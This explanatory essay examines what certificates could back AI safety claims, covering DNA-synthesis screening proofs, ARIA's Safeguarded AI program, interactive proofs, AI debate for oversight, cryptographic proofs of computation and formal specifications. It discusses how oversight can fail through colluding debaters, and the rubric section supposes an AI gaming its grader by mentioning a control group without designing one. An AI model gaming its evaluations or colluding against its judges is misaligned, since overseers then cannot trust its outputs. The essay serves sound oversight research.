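Machines assemble custom DNA for laboratories, and a malicious customer could order part of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. If an AI system submits a sequence and claims that the sequence is harmless, what could it send as a certificate?

Taken literally, the claim covers every person, every use and every indirect effect. In the online discussion of Dickson's article, a commenter compares proving it to proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. We can prove what the program itself does, but the proof would also need a description of every server it might contact. Biology is harder because nobody has the source code. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

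Ammann proposes a narrower claim, that a particular virus cannot infect a human. A checker would take every pairing of a protein from the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the pair could let the virus in. A virus with 10 proteins and a list of 3,000 human ones would give 30,000 pairs. Each pair requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not of a whole body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

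But a checker could clear HIV if it tested only whether a single pair of viral and human proteins was sufficient for entry, because HIV usually enters a cell by attaching to two different human proteins, one after the other. To catch HIV, the checker would have to flag any pair that might contribute to entry, and so would reject more harmless sequences. A sequence can also be dangerous without infecting anyone, for example if it lets bacteria produce a toxin. And the model of how two proteins interact is an empirical theory, so its errors carry over to any proof based on it.

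Steve Omohundro later proposed, in a comment on Ammann's article, that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences. He said that he and Tegmark had not meant that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. With a list, the certificate is trivial because the checker only has to look up the submitted sequence. Omohundro's proofs would establish that no one can make the machine produce a sequence that is not on the list.

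People could realistically certify that claim, but it is no longer the claim that the sequence is harmless. The board now makes the biological judgment and could be wrong, and a researcher with a new and useful sequence must wait for approval. If the list includes short pieces, someone might also join permitted pieces into a forbidden sequence. The critics had some reason for their broader reading, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI agent that verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit.

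### ARIA's change of direction

The British research agency ARIA has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could safely manage physical systems, and so to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verifier.

The plan has changed twice. ARIA first cancelled a competition to develop specialized AI for the work and moved the £18 million to tools for modeling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The projects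 include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

Ammann, who now directs the program, adds another reason in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026): international agreement to put verifiers between powerful AI and the world had become less likely.

ARIA's program now concentrates on software, though its existing physical projects are continuing, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The change was not a response to a failure of world models. Formal methods already had a good record in software. In an earlier American program, verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into a power station or a laboratory, but it would not resolve the doubts about modeling biology or society.

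### Four reasons a certificate may be missing

Some claims are precise but have no known short proof. One example is the claim that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. The rules determine whether this is true, but no known method could prove the answer without covering an astronomical number of positions. Someone may still find a short proof.

Empirical claims lack certificates because evidence makes them more or less probable but does not prove them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. However, a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 percent chance of passing the test. At 95 percent confidence, the test rules out only rates above about three per million miles. Even that assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers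 might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A checker can confirm the calculation, but not that the test represented future driving.

Claims about the future lack a checkable certificate even when the present is well understood. A proof can establish that the lights will stay on if demand stays below 100 megawatts, but not that demand will stay there. Later events may show whether it did, but too late for anyone who had to decide beforehand. Using powerful AI makes prediction harder still, because it changes the conditions the forecast relied on.

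Other claims are overall judgments with no agreed criterion. Suppose one research plan is likely to produce a modest result, while another will probably fail but might transform the field. Two experts who agree on all the facts and probabilities could still disagree about which plan is better. The results would not settle the disagreement, since a plan that failed may still have been the better bet. No checker can test the claim that one plan is better until someone defines "better".

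The claim that a DNA sequence is harmless has most of these difficulties because it depends on evidence about biology, on what people will do with the sequence and on what counts as harm.

### Questioning a stronger prover

When a claim is precise but has no short proof, a checker can sometimes use an interactive proof instead of a certificate. The checker, which can be much weaker than the prover, asks the prover questions that it can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

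Take the claim that two graphs have different structures, so that no renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. If the graphs had the same structure, the renaming would be a certificate. No one knows a short certificate that works for every pair of different graphs, but the checker can do the following:

1. Secretly pick one of the two graphs at random.
2. Shuffle the names of its vertices and send the result to the prover.
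3. Ask which graph it came from.

If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no clue, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, however intelligent it is. The checker must trust its own random choices and keep them secret. Unlike a certificate, a record of the conversation would not convince anyone else, because the two parties could have agreed on the answers in advance.

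In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof that can also show that a formula is unsatisfiable. The checker has a manageable amount of work, but the prover may still have to do an enormous amount.

Debate uses two provers who argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Suppose one AI claims to know the sum of 1,024 numbers and another disputes it. The claimant must give separate totals for the two halves of the list. If the overall sum is wrong, at least one of these totals is wrong, and the challenger picks it. They then divide that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up, so a claimant who gives correct totals always wins.

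The judge does not have to trust either debater, but must trust that they are not colluding and that the honest one can find the other's mistakes. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how the second condition may fail when an argument has so many plausible steps that neither debater can locate the faulty one. The judge must also be able to settle the final point, but a debate about two research plans may end in a question that is as much a matter of judgment as the original one, such as whether a surprising result is worth a year's delay.

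In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models debated questions about a story that the judges could not read, though the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent without help. The conditions favored debate, and the story contained the answers, so the result is good evidence that debate can help people extract facts from a source but weaker evidence about questions that have no such source.

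### Certifying the process or the score

Cryptographic proofs of computation solve a different problem, which is to show that a company ran a stated program on a stated input and got a stated output. A customer can check the proof much faster than they could rerun the program. A zero-knowledge version can also keep the input secret. Ammann suggests using such proofs to show that a computing center stayed within a limit on AI training, or that a screening program did not flag a DNA sequence.

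The customer still has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the program. If the program compares sequences with a list of known pathogens, the proof shows that the program found no match. A new pathogen missing from the list would pass, and the proof would still be valid. Likewise, a proof that a particular AI model produced an answer rules out a substituted model or an altered answer, but it does not show that the answer is true.

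When a judgment has no agreed criterion, developers can write a rubric and have a person or another AI model award points. A rubric for research plans might ask whether the plan has a clear hypothesis, a suitable control group and a realistic budget. This makes scores more consistent and gives people something specific to dispute. But the user must trust that the grader applied the rubric correctly and that the rubric captures what matters. A dull plan could satisfy every item while a better one loses points for an uncertain budget. An AI system trained to raise its score may learn to mention a control group without designing one that would work.

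### Letting people check the question

Some researchers see formal methods as a way for people to oversee AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) begins with a colleague's worry that AI models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it and trust it. For a formal proof, people need to check only that the formal statement is the intended one, because Lean checks the rest.

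Miranda mainly argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. He also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and that someone who does not understand the statement cannot oversee anything. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May 2026, Miranda admitted that he did not understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He took this as a reason to rely more on formalization, because expert readers will not be able to keep up.

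The method works best when the statement is much shorter than the proof, as it is for Fermat's Last Theorem. For a power grid, the statement includes a model of the lines, the weather and the customers, and people have to check all of it. Better theorem provers do not reduce that work. Ammann similarly argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can review what many AI agents produce.

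Miranda thinks this approach could extend very far, and sees no reason in principle why even love could not be expressed formally. He may be right that a sufficiently rich language could describe it. But people who disagree about what love or harm means would write different definitions, and checking a proof would not settle which one to use.
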